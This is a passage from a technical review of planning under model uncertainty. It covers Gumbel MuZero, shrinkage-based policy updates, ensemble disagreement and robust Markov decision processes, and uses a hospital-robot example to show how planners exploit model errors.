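Danihelka and colleagues prove that their search does at least as well on average as the policy network alone, even with very few simulations. The candidates always include a default action, the one with the highest g(a) + log π(a), and choosing it every time would be equivalent to following the network. If the search chooses another action, that action has a higher total score despite its lower g(a) + log π(a), so its value must be higher. The final choice is therefore never worse than the default, whatever the random numbers were.

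The proof requires the values to be correct. Otherwise, it shows only that the predicted value improves. Suppose the hospital robot's policy takes the corridor on 90% of trips and the basement on 10%. The corridor actually takes 10 minutes and the basement 20, so its trips average 11. Its map gives 10 minutes for the corridor and 7 for the basement. If the robot evaluates both routes and puts enough weight on the results, it will always take the basement. The predicted average falls from 9.7 minutes to 7, while the true average rises from 11 to 20.

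Later papers don't always mention this condition. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses Gumbel AlphaZero and describes it as guaranteeing policy improvement, without stating the condition. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) lists reliable value estimates and correct backups among the assumptions. It adapts the search to robots with many joints by dividing each joint's range into bins and sampling combinations of bins. The search runs for several rounds at the same state, and each round keeps the best-scored candidate from the previous round.

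With a fixed scoring function, the best score can therefore never fall from one round to the next. According to the paper, this does not guarantee a better policy. A candidate that the model overrates also survives from round to round, and each new batch may contain another.

### Results at the smallest budgets

In the original 2022 experiments on 9×9 Go, MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. Each setting had only two training runs. The trained agents played with 800 simulations per move, so the result shows that two simulations are enough to train a good network, but not that they are enough to play well.

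The Atari agents kept their small simulation budgets during play. Across ten runs on Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed to learn with four or fewer simulations, while Gumbel MuZero again learned with two. The improvement came from how Gumbel MuZero sampled and chose its actions, not from sequential halving, because with up to 18 simulations each candidate action got only one.

A smaller budget also saves computation. On 9×9 Go, when generating games was the bottleneck, training steps were 11 times faster with 16 simulations than with 200, and 24 times faster with four. With 400 simulations per move, the Gumbel versions were no worse than the originals on full-size Go and chess, so they mainly help when the budget is small.

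Gumbel MuZero did worse with a large k on Beam Rider, an Atari game in which the screen does not show everything relevant, because it gave too little weight to what the policy network had learned. Even the standard board-game setting puts a heavy weight on values. After two simulations per action, a lead of 0.1 in average value outweighs a 180-fold difference in the network's probabilities. The weight barely grows with more evidence, from 51 when the most visited action has one simulation to 56 when it has six.

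*Multiagent Gumbel MuZero* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to teams of agents, where the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. It draws joint actions without replacement by adding one agent's action at a time and keeping only the top-ranked partial combinations, so it never has to list every joint action.

### Giving each action its own weight

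Gumbel MuZero applies a single weight to all the values at a position, even if the search has simulated one action six times and another only once. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, give each action its own weight. Their rule for updating the policy is

new π(a) ∝ π(a) · exp[ (1/β) · τ²/(τ² + σ²(a)) · A(a) ],

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to sum to 1. A(a) is the action's estimated advantage, which is its value minus the average value of the current policy. Its error variance is σ²(a), the assumed variance of true advantages is τ², and a larger β keeps the new policy closer to the old one.

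The factor τ²/(τ² + σ²(a)) is the shrinkage that Smith and Winkler proposed to correct for the optimizer's curse. If τ² is 1 and the error variance is 1/N after N simulations, the factor is 0.50 after one simulation, 0.67 after two and 0.86 after six. An uncertain action that looks good therefore gains less probability, and one that looks bad loses less, whereas pessimism would lower the scores of both.

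The weights have to apply to advantages, not raw values. Oren and colleagues give an example with two actions worth 1 and 2, weights of 10 and 1, and initial probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Weighting the raw values would give the worse action a probability of 99.9%.

The derivation assumes that every value estimate is the true value plus a normally distributed error, with errors that average zero and are independent across states and actions. The "optimal" in the title means optimal for a particular objective, which is based on these assumptions and some further simplifications. Repeated updates provably converge to the best policy if the errors are also independent from one round to the next, the rule is given their variances, and the variances shrink to zero.

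### Testing the update rule

Oren and colleagues first tested the rule where its assumptions hold. They computed exact values in 20 small grid mazes, added random errors that averaged zero, and gave the rule the variance of each error. Over 100 runs per maze, it beat every alternative, and its lead grew with the noise. Pessimistic versions of the standard rules, which used lower confidence bounds, did not help. A likely reason is that the errors changed in every round. An action that looked too good in one round would probably not look too good in the next, so avoiding uncertain actions had a drawback and prevented no lasting mistakes.

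An experiment in the appendix adds the same noise to estimates updated by only one step per round, instead of to the exact values, so the errors no longer average zero. The new rule was still the best, but by less, and its lead no longer grew with the noise. The best settings for τ and β were also much larger. A larger τ brings every action's factor closer to 1, so the best version of the rule made less use of the differences in uncertainty. This is a mild test of bias, because the updates use the true rules of the maze and the estimates can become more accurate over the rounds, whereas a planner with a wrong model would keep making the same mistake.

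Oren and colleagues added the rule to Gumbel AlphaZero for 9×9 Go and assumed the error variance was proportional to 1/N(a). With 64 simulations per move and five training runs per agent, the new version was 107.8 Elo points stronger than the original, equivalent to winning about 65% of games against it. Adding an action-value head, an extra network output that predicts a value for each action, including untried ones, increased the lead to 277 points, or about 83% of games. The same addition made the original Gumbel AlphaZero worse. The separate predictions had larger errors than the single value they replaced, and only the new rule accounts for that.

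A further test isolated the effect of search by using the same trained network for every agent, with budgets from 8 to 256 simulations in 9×9 Go and chess. The new rule was the strongest at every budget when it used the action-value head, which predicts the value of each action before the search tries it. Without the head, it matched or beat the old rule at most budgets but did worse at 8 and 24 simulations. All budgets used the same settings, chosen with 64 simulations in Go, so retuning might close the gap. The evidence for using the new rule with only a handful of evaluations therefore depends on having a network that can make these action-value predictions.

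Oren and colleagues also checked whether the network's errors were normally distributed. They compared its action values with one-step predictions in 8,192 Go positions and found that the errors were roughly normal, with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. However, they first subtracted the average error in each position, which removes any bias shared by all the moves in that position. The one-step predictions also came from the same network's state values, so the comparison would miss any error common to both.

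The 1/N(a) estimate has a similar weakness. A search visits an action more often partly because its early estimates were high by luck. The paper acknowledges that the resulting overestimate "does not shrink like 1/N". It therefore weights each visited action by √(1 + N(a)) instead of 1 + N(a) when training the action-value head, so the weight rises more slowly with the number of visits. The update rule still uses 1/N(a).

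### Measuring the spread during the search

Visit counts alone don't show how noisy each action's simulations are. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, measures the noise by recording the spread of the values that the search finds for each action. One of the paper's two selection rules, PUCT-V, uses

Q(a) + c₁ · π(a) · s(a) · √N/(1 + N(a)) + c₂ · π(a) · log N/(1 + N(a)),

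where s(a) is the standard deviation of the action's simulated values. Actions with variable results get more simulations, and actions with consistent results get fewer. The last term keeps the search from abandoning an action whose first few results happened to agree. After one simulation s(a) is zero, so at the smallest budgets the rule has little variance information to work with.

Weichart trained agents on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 64 simulations per move and at least three runs per setting. PUCT-V beat AlphaZero's rule on the two games with random events, Asterix and Seaquest, and did about as well on the deterministic ones, with no measurable extra time. Weichart tested the trained policy networks without any search, so these results also concern training rather than planning at decision time.

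### What more simulations cannot correct

The theory behind sequential halving assumes that repeated evaluations of an option are independent draws that average out to its true value (*Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, 2026). Simulations in a flawed model average out to the model's predicted value instead. Sequential halving is then an efficient way to find the plan with the highest predicted value, which may be the plan whose value the model overestimates most.

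The hospital robot's simulated basement trips were all short, so the basement would probably survive every round of halving. Their lengths also varied little, so PUCT-V would treat the route as well understood. In Oren and colleagues' rule, the basement's factor would move closer to 1 with each simulation, and the robot would rely more on the wrong estimate. The factor would stay low only if σ² accounted for the map's lack of data about the basement, which the robot cannot detect by counting its simulations.

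## How do ensembles correct a plan?

A second map, trained slightly differently, might give the hospital robot a different time for the basement route. The difference would be a warning, which repeated simulations with one map cannot give. An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task, and ensemble disagreement is the spread of their predictions. Planners use this disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

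### Training the members

Models trained in exactly the same way would make identical predictions, so something in the training has to vary. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, varied the data. They trained five neural networks and drew a dataset for each by sampling the recorded transitions with replacement until it was as large as the original. Each dataset leaves out about 37% of the original transitions, so an event that the robot recorded only once is missing from the data of roughly a third of the networks.

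Other ensembles train every network on the same data but vary the initial weights. Networks that fit the data equally well can still extrapolate differently. *Efficient TDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) gives its planner for simulated robots four "dynamics heads", which start from different weights and each predict the next state. The heads share the network that encodes observations, which saves computation, but an error in that network affects all of them.

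Each member of the 2018 ensemble, known as PETS, predicts a probability distribution over next states instead of a single state. This lets a planner separate uncertainty due to limited data (epistemic) from randomness in the environment (aleatoric). Suppose two members each simulate a route twice. If both give 8 and 12 minutes, their predictions match, and the variation comes from something random, such as the lift. If one gives 8 minutes both times and the other gives 12 both times, the variation comes from a difference between the members, which more data could resolve. With only one simulation per member, a planner can't tell these cases apart.

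### From several predictions to one score

There are four common ways to turn the members' predictions into a score for a plan:

- Take the mean.
- Take the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, a form of pessimism.
- Take the minimum. This becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows, since each added member can only lower it.
- Pass "particles" through different members. PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, runs each through the plan with one of the members, and averages the total rewards.

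The particle method scores each possible future separately, then averages the scores. It therefore never plans for an average of the futures themselves, such as a lift halfway between two floors. But averaging the scores does not penalise disagreement between the futures in itself.

Suppose four members predict the values of three plans:

| Plan | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation | Minimum |
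|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0.71 | 8.29 | 8 |
| B | 14 | 13 | 2 | 11 | 10 | 4.74 | 5.26 | 2 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

A planner that used only the first member would choose B. B's mean is also higher than A's, but only by 1 point. Subtracting one standard deviation from each mean puts A ahead of B, as does using the minimum across members instead of the mean. Subtracting any multiple of the standard deviation above about 0.25 is enough.

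With C included, every ensemble rule chooses C. If C's true value is 3, the members all make the same error. Averaging doesn't remove that error, and a penalty on their spread doesn't lower C's score because the spread is zero. An ensemble of maps could fail in the same way if every map estimated unfamiliar routes from their length, since they would all give about 7 minutes for the basement route. Ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's answers, can have the same problem.

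### What the extra members cost

Scoring a plan with K ensemble members takes K times as many model evaluations as scoring it with one. EfficientTDMPC, the planner by Evers and colleagues, normally samples 512 plans in each of six iterations, or 3,072 plans per decision. Simulating each plan with all four of its heads takes 12,288 runs. A graphics card can do this quickly with small networks, but four copies of the video model that needed four minutes per robot action would need 16 minutes if they ran one after another.

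When the budget is small, extra members also leave fewer evaluations for other plans. Suppose that true values are normally distributed with variance 1, and a planner ranks N plans by a mean prediction whose error variance is e². The same shrinkage calculation that corrected the best-looking plan's score gives the average true value of the chosen plan:

m(N) / √(1 + e²),

where m(N) is the average of the largest of N standard normal draws. More plans raise the numerator, and more members reduce e². The table compares ways to spend 16 evaluations, with one evaluation per member and plan. In the last column, half of each member's error variance comes from an error that all members share.

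| Split | Error variance 1, independent members | Error variance 9, independent members | Error variance 9, half of it shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 plans, 1 member | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 8 plans, 2 members | 1.16 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 4 plans, 4 members | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

Extra members help here only when the errors are large and mostly independent. This calculation assumes every plan is equally uncertain, so it leaves out the main benefit of disagreement between members, which is to identify plans like B. A compromise would be to score many plans with one member and run the others only on the plans that score best, but this can discard a good plan that the first member scores too low. In the example, keeping the first member's top two would drop A.

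Particles also add sampling noise. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (Sharma and Precup, 2026) avoids this noise by merging the members' predictions into one normal distribution. Its mean is the average of the members' means, and its variance is their average variance plus the variance of their means. If two members predict positions 0 and 4, each with variance 1, the merged prediction has mean 2 and variance 1 + 4 = 5. If the value function is made of bell-shaped curves, a formula gives its exact expected value under the merged distribution.

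In their illustration, one action has an expected value of 0.057 and another 0.025, and only a narrow range of outcomes is worth much. A planner that averages a few samples often picks the worse action, because most samples miss that range. The formula always picks the better action under the given model. Sharma and Precup use it to train a value function, not to score long plans. Each ensemble member still has to make a prediction.

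### What averaging achieves

In 2018, PETS showed that planning with a learned neural-network model could compete with methods that learn without one. It planned with CEM and replanned after every action. On four simulated control tasks, it matched the final performance of PPO, a standard model-free method, in fewer than 100 trials. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, it needed 125 times fewer samples than PPO.

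Chua and colleagues compared four kinds of model, and ensembles of probabilistic networks did best overall. A single probabilistic network came second, ahead of an ensemble of networks that each predicted one outcome, so representing randomness helped more than using an ensemble did. How the planner passed uncertainty from step to step made only a small difference.

EfficientTDMPC tests more directly whether averaging prevents a planner from exploiting model errors. On four tasks, Evers and colleagues restored partly trained agents and planned from 512 recorded states. They planned twice from each state, once with a single dynamics head and value network, and once with the average over four dynamics heads and two value networks. They then ran the chosen actions in the simulator.

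The single-head planner predicted a large advantage over the action the policy network would have taken without planning. In the simulator, its plans scored much lower than predicted and often did worse than the policy's action. The ensemble planner predicted a smaller advantage, which agreed more closely with the simulator. But the simulator ran only three steps, and the learned value networks estimated everything after that. An error common to both value networks would therefore raise both the predicted and the simulated scores.

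Larger ensembles also made agents learn faster. Evers and colleagues added dynamics heads to an existing method, BMPC, and measured the area under the learning curve on five tasks. The area rose by 10% with two heads, 22% with four and 33% with eight. Their full system used four heads to limit training time. Training took 47 minutes per 100,000 decisions, compared with 45 for BMPC, but only because they sampled an eighth as many plans in another part of training. The agents also used the ensemble to train their value networks, so these gains do not measure the benefit of averaging at decision time alone.

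### When a penalty helps

EfficientTDMPC can also subtract a penalty for disagreement, but only in "reanalyze", a training step that replans from stored states to produce fresh targets for the policy network. The robot never carries out these plans, so no new data corrects a plan that the model overrates. The penalty is β (normally 10) times the estimated standard error of the mean of eight predictions. At β = 10, this is about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the predictions, so β is not comparable with the multiples in the four-member example. According to the paper, the formula understates the uncertainty because the eight predictions share heads and are not independent.

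Across eight tasks, the penalty helped on those that can end early, for example when a robot falls, but not on the others. Evers and colleagues therefore use it only for tasks that can end early, a rule they have not tested on other benchmarks. On a humanoid walking task where the penalty helped, β = 10 worked better than 1, 3 or 30.

Applying the same penalty while the robot acted brought no further improvement on four humanoid tasks. One plausible reason is that acting on an overrated plan produces data that corrects the overestimate. A robot that chose C would earn 3 instead of the predicted 12, and the next round of training could lower the prediction. The experiment applied the penalty while the robot acted in both training and evaluation, so it does not show whether a penalty would help an already trained planner that must get a single decision right.

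### Learning which members to trust

The rules so far give every member equal weight. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead adjusts the weights according to how well each member predicts the transitions. Each of the K members starts with a weight of 1/K. After each transition, the method multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member gave to the transition, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

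Suppose the robot in the example makes one move, and the third member had given the outcome a probability of 0.4 while the others had each given it 0.1. The third member's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.57, and the other weights fall to 0.14 each. If the members' predictions for the plans don't change, the weighted mean is now 9.4 for A and 6.6 for B, so the planner ranks A above B even without a penalty. C still scores 12, because no member predicts its outcome more accurately.

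Chen and colleagues acknowledge that in some situations none of the members may predict well, so they also subtract a penalty from each reward. The penalty is proportional to how much the members disagree about the sum of the reward and the predicted value of the next state. Disagreement about details that don't affect value therefore doesn't increase the penalty.

The method works offline, so it trains on a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more. It sets the initial weights from a recorded trajectory and keeps updating them inside the tree, using simulated transitions. Adjusting the weights reduced prediction error in 10 of 12 locomotion datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. The error fell from 201.5 to 37.6 on one dataset from the one-legged hopper, but changed by only about 3% or less on the half-cheetah.

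The trained policies averaged 80.25 on those 12 datasets, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a strong reference agent. The best competing method in the main comparison, MOBILE, averaged 76.50. Just over half of this lead came from one dataset of random hopper movements, where the new method scored 31.4 and MOBILE scored 8.0. Removing the penalty lowered the new method's average score, so pessimism still helped even with the weights adjusted.

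Chen and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated tokamak, a device for controlling nuclear fusion. Their baseline, which weighted the ensemble members equally, had an average tracking error of 71. Adjusting the weights reduced this to 28, and adding tree search reduced it to 21. The simulator was a learned model, and each result came from three training runs. In both sets of experiments the final policy ran without search, so the results show that the planner can train a good policy but don't measure how well it chooses actions at decision time.

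*Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RefPlan, which plans at decision time. It uses a network trained to turn the robot's recent experience into a belief about how the environment works. Before each action, the planner draws up to 16 samples from this belief. For each sample, it simulates many plans suggested by an existing policy and averages them, giving more weight to those with higher predicted returns. It then averages the resulting plans across the samples. Like LOOP, an earlier planner, RefPlan also penalises disagreement within an ensemble.

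Averaging plans can be risky. If one sampled plan passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right, their average may run into it. According to the paper, choosing among the sampled plans may work better in such cases.

Jeong and colleagues used RefPlan to improve five kinds of offline policy on 15 D4RL datasets, with three training runs each. RefPlan raised scores by 11.6% on average, compared with 5.3% for LOOP. On six datasets, they also gave LOOP 16 times its usual number of samples to match RefPlan's largest budget, which raised LOOP's score by 0.3 to 1.3 points. RefPlan was still ahead on all six, by 10 points on one walking dataset but by only 0.1 and 0.3 on the two hopper datasets. Extra samples therefore did little for LOOP, though modelling the belief sometimes helped too little to matter.

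In further tests, the robots started in unfamiliar states. One walking policy scored 109 under normal conditions but 65 from these starts. LOOP raised this to 86 and RefPlan to 93. RefPlan beat LOOP in seven of nine such comparisons. When the researchers changed the half-cheetah's environment, RefPlan earned nearly twice LOOP's return on a steep slope (6,238 against 3,245), but the two were close on a gentle slope (2,435 and 2,363). The paper reports that performance still dropped notably in the changed environments.

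### Carrying uncertainty through a search tree

A tree search combines many predictions, so it has to combine their uncertainties too. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) proposes Epistemic MCTS, a method for AlphaZero and MuZero that carries the uncertainties up the tree alongside the values. It works with any estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In the paper's experiments, the estimates come from how often the agent has visited similar states, or from a network whose prediction error is high in unfamiliar states. Another network predicts the uncertainty of the value at the leaves of the tree.

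For one simulation of T steps, the variance of the predicted return is

Var(r₀) + γ²Var(r₁) + … + γ²ᵀVar(V),

where V is the predicted value of the last state. The discount factor appears squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If they are not, adding the discounted standard deviations gives a safe upper bound.

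The search then averages the standard deviations of all the simulations that passed through an action. If each has a standard deviation of 2, the action's uncertainty is still 2 after a hundred simulations. Treating the simulations as independent would reduce it to 0.2, but they all use the same model, so they may share the same errors. Unlike the 1/N(a) estimate of error variance, this uncertainty does not shrink just because the search runs longer.

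To choose an action, Epistemic MCTS adds β times this uncertainty to each action's average value, along with the usual bonus for actions it has seldom simulated. A positive β makes the search optimistic, so it leads the agent towards states where it could learn something. In the four-member example, adding one standard deviation gives 9.7 for A, 14.7 for B and 12 for C. An agent that is still learning would try B, because the result would show which members were right. A robot with only one chance to deliver a parcel might subtract the standard deviation instead.

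Oren and colleagues tested optimism on Deep Sea, a square grid in which the agent moves down one row at a time and chooses left or right. The main reward is in the bottom right corner, and every step towards it incurs a small penalty. On a grid of 50 rows, random moves reach the corner about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

Ordinary AlphaZero failed on every grid size, except in one run on the smallest grid, where the initial data happened to include a path to the reward. Epistemic MCTS solved grids of up to 50 rows, and the experience it needed grew more slowly than exponentially with grid size. A version of MuZero that used uncertainty to choose actions, but did not carry it through the search, solved the 40-row grid in only two of five runs and the 50-row grid in none. In tests on writing short programs in a language with a single instruction, Epistemic MCTS found a correct program for the harder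 of two tasks with far fewer samples than AlphaZero.

During evaluation, Oren and colleagues set β to zero, so the agent ignored uncertainty. They propose a negative β for pessimistic search, particularly when the agent must learn from fixed data, but they do not test it. Such a search might avoid plan C if it led through unfamiliar states, even though all four members agree about its value. It would also penalize an unfamiliar plan that the model happened to predict correctly.

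## How does planning for the worst plausible model work?

Taking the minimum over an ensemble is an informal way to plan for the worst case. In robust planning, the formal version, the designer specifies which models of the world count as possible, and the planner chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

### Replacing one model with a set

*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) developed the standard version, the robust Markov decision process. Both address the same problem, which is that transition probabilities are estimated from limited data, and a policy that is optimal for the estimates can perform badly if the estimates are inaccurate.

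In a robust Markov decision process, every state s and action a has an ambiguity set P(s,a). This set contains all the probability distributions over next states that the planner treats as possible, usually those within a distance ρ, called the radius, of the estimated distribution. A policy's robust value is its expected return under the worst distributions in these sets. If each set contains the true distribution, the policy's true value can't be lower than its robust value.

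The best robust value satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

V(s) = maxₐ min Σ p(s′) · [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the minimum over all distributions p in P(s,a). Without the minimum, this is the equation for ordinary planning. The minimum acts like an imaginary adversary, who sees the planner's action and then picks the worst distribution in that action's set.

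Iyengar proved that this equation gives the correct worst-case value if the sets are "rectangular", meaning that the adversary's choice for one state and action never limits its choices for others. The planner can then work backwards through many small problems instead of solving one large one.

The small problems are easy to solve. Under total variation, a common measure of distance, the radius ρ is the amount of probability the adversary may move. The planner sorts the next states by value, takes probability ρ from the best ones and gives it to the worst. Nilim and El Ghaoui showed in a 2003 conference paper that their version of robust planning adds almost no computation. It also needs no extra model evaluations, unlike an ensemble.

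### How the shape of the set changes the choice

Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, for an expected reward of 0.7, and a safe action gives 0.6 for certain. With a total-variation radius of 0.2, the adversary can lower the risky action's chance of reward to 0.5, which reduces its value to 0.5. If the adversary can move probability to any outcome, it can also make the safe action give nothing with probability 0.2, which reduces its value to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The risky action is then still slightly better. But if the planner knows the safe action's reward exactly, that action keeps its value of 0.6 and is the better choice.

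Two other distances are common. The Wasserstein distance multiplies the amount of probability moved by how far it moves. The chi-squared distance divides the squared change in each outcome's probability by the estimated probability, then adds up the results. An outcome with zero estimated probability therefore keeps zero probability, so the adversary cannot change the safe action's payoff. For the risky action, the worst-case expected payoff under the chi-squared distance is √ρ standard deviations below the estimated mean.

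| Ambiguity set | Risky action | Safe action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.60 | Risky |
| Total variation 0.2, any outcome allowed | 0.50 | 0.48 | Risky |
| Total variation 0.2, safe action known exactly | 0.50 | 0.60 | Safe |
| Wasserstein 0.2, distance measured in payoff | 0.50 | 0.40 | Risky |
| Chi-squared 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Safe |

The risky action's worst case is about 0.5 in all four robust versions, so the choice depends on the safe action's worst case within the set of plausible models. In the second row, the planner chooses the safe action once the set's radius exceeds 0.25.

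Using the same radius for every action would not stop the hospital robot from choosing the basement. Suppose no trip can take longer than 20 minutes, and treat the map's times as certain. With a total-variation radius of 0.2 on every route, the worst-case expected time is 12 minutes for the corridor and 9.6 for the basement, so the robot still takes the basement. It would need a larger radius for the basement, which it has never driven. With a radius of 0.05 for the corridor and 0.5 for the basement, the worst cases are 10.5 and 13.5 minutes, so the robot takes the corridor.

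Such radii can be set statistically. Iyengar builds the sets from confidence regions, which are larger where there is less data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* does the same with a recorded history of states and actions, choosing a region that contains the unknown probabilities with a probability set in advance. Confidence regions address epistemic uncertainty but not model inadequacy. More data would only shrink the region for the robot's courtyard time around the map's misleading 12-minute average.

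### Robust tree search

Iyengar's equation requires a value for every state, which is impractical in large problems. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2025), Dam, Panaganti and colleagues combined the worst-case calculation with MCTS in a method called Robust-Power-UCT. They describe it as the first MCTS method for robust reinforcement learning, but *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) lists two earlier tree searches that account for model uncertainty. RAMCP (2019) guards against a wrong prior over models, and UA-MCTS (2024) handles only deterministic problems.

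Robust-Power-UCT simulates ordinary transitions from its simulator and counts how often each action leads to each next state. It then updates values in two steps:

1. The value of an action is its worst-case reward plus γ times the worst-case average value of the next states. The ambiguity set is a ball of radius ρ around the observed frequencies.
2. The value of a state is a power mean of its action values. The search raises each value to the power p, averages the results in proportion to visits, and takes the p-th root.

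With p = 1, the power mean is the plain average that MCTS normally uses, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. The power mean of two equally visited actions worth 0.4 and 0.8 is 0.60 at p = 1 and 0.63 at p = 2. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann, 2024) introduced the non-robust version of the method, Stochastic-Power-UCT. It uses the power mean as a compromise between the average, which underestimates the state's value because it includes visits to bad actions, and the maximum, which overestimates it.

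The search also uses a larger exploration bonus than usual. In the version with the best guaranteed rate, it is

C · N(s)^(1/4) / √N(s,a),

where N(s) and N(s,a) are visit counts, as before. The usual bonus has √(ln N(s)) in place of N(s)^(1/4). After 4,000 visits to a state, the new term is 8.0 and the old one 2.9, so the search explores more for the same constant. The larger bonus corrects a gap in the original theory of UCT, which assumed that estimates inside the tree settle down faster than they do. The search is therefore optimistic about actions it has sampled too little, but pessimistic about its simulator.

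Dam, Panaganti and colleagues prove that, with suitable constants, the average estimate at the root approaches the robust value with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations. Quadrupling the simulations therefore halves the bound on the error. Ordinary MCTS has the same rate. The bound also contains a constant that depends on the number of states and actions and the depth of the search, but its size cannot be determined from the analysis. For a planner with 16 simulations, the bound may be too loose to be useful.

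The estimate also converges to the robust value rather than the true value. With a total-variation radius of 0.2, the risky action's estimate would approach 0.5 whether its true chance of reward is 0.7 or 0.1. Protection against model error comes only from the radius, which the designer must choose.

### What the experiments measured

Dam and colleagues compared Robust-Power-UCT with Stochastic-Power-UCT on three problems, using 100 random seeds and a radius of 0.5 for all three distances. That radius makes planning more cautious under total variation, where it would lower the risky action's value to 0.20, than under chi-squared, where it would lower the value only to 0.38.

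In the Gambler's Problem, a player starts with 5 units and bets until reaching 10 or going broke. The planners used 2,000 simulations with an assumed 40%, 60% or 80% chance of winning each bet, and the researchers then varied the actual chance. According to the paper, the robust planners did better than the baseline when the actual chance was lower than assumed, because they made several small bets instead of one large one.

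That explanation conflicts with the game's mathematics. If the chance of winning each bet is 0.4, staking all 5 units at once wins 40% of the time, and no strategy can do better. Betting one unit at a time wins only 12% of the time. Small bets are better when the odds are favourable, and win 88% of the time at 0.6. A planner that prepares for unfavourable odds should therefore bet boldly, so it is unclear why the robust planners have an advantage.

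The researchers also varied the radius from 0.1 to 0.9, using the Wasserstein distance and an assumed chance of 0.6. Small radii gave better results when the actual chance was at least 0.6. Large radii gave steadier results and did better when the actual chance was lower.

In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4×4 grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. When the agent slips, a random move replaces the one it chose. The table gives success rates with 4,000 simulations for several pairs of simulated and actual slip probabilities.

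| Simulator's slip | Actual slip | Baseline | Total variation | Chi-squared | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 71% | 71% | 62% | 72% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 34% | 39% | 33% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 65% | 68% | 95% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 15% | 18% | 55% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 10% | 12% | 35% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 7% | 8% | 18% | 20% |

The Wasserstein planner outperformed the baseline when the simulator was wrong, but most of that lead has nothing to do with the mismatch. With a simulated slip of 0.3 and an actual slip of 0.5, it succeeded 20% of the time and the baseline 7%. The lead was larger when the simulator was exactly right, with both slips at 0.3, at 32% to 10%. Both planners therefore lost about a third of their successes when the simulator was wrong.

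A shortage of simulations is a more likely explanation. At an actual slip of 0.3, the baseline succeeded 71% of the time with a simulator that never slips, but only 10% with the correct one. Without slips, each action has a single outcome. With slips, each action can have several, so 4,000 simulations cover less of the tree. The results of Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann also suggest that the baseline needed more simulations. On their own slippery 4×4 lake, all the methods they tested had an average discounted reward between 0.13 and 0.23 with 4,096 simulations, and between 0.44 and 0.50 with 64 times as many.

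The 2025 paper suggests that the robust planners may do better without a mismatch because caution makes decisions more reliable. Caution might help a search that has too few simulations. Testing a robust planner with a radius of zero would show how much of the lead comes from pessimism and how much from other differences between the programs, but the paper does not report this test. It also does not show how the methods would compare if the baseline had enough simulations to solve the problem.

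The rows with a slip-free simulator are a better test of model error, because all the planners started from 100%. At an actual slip of 0.3, the Wasserstein planner did about as well as the baseline. At 0.5, it scored 45% and the baseline 34%, a difference that could be chance if each of the 100 seeds was one attempt. The chi-squared planner did no better than the baseline at either slip level. This is expected in theory, because a chi-squared set around a simulator that never slips contains no distribution with slips.

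The third problem was deciding when to exercise an American option, a financial contract that its holder can use at any time before it expires. In the planners' model, the price rose with probability 0.5 at each step. When the researchers raised the actual probability to 0.8, the baseline's average reward fell from about 5 to nearly zero, while the robust planners' rewards stayed steady. When the model's probability was 0.6, the robust planners' returns were again steady but conservative.

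### Worst-case choice with a limited number of simulations

Researchers who use simulations to compare designs, such as staffing levels or schedules, face a simpler version of the planner's problem. They have k alternatives and m plausible models, and want the alternative with the lowest worst-case average cost across the models. *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best* (Fan, Hong and Zhang, 2019) gives procedures that find it with a chosen probability, such as 95%, while treating differences below a chosen size as unimportant.

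With ten alternatives and ten models, there are 100 combinations to simulate. A procedure that finds the worst model for every alternative and then compares the results must get 99 comparisons right. Fan and colleagues show that k + m − 2 correct comparisons, or 18 in this case, are enough. The procedure must find the worst model for the best alternative, but it can reject any other alternative once one plausible model makes it bad enough. In the earlier four-member ensemble, plan A's lowest prediction was 8, so the third member's prediction of 2 for plan B is enough to reject B, whatever the other members predict.

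With fewer comparisons, each can have a larger chance of error, so fewer simulations are enough. Treating all 99 comparisons as necessary took 50% to 90% more simulations across the tests. A second procedure, which drops models and alternatives as evidence accumulates, needed far fewer simulations than the first, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

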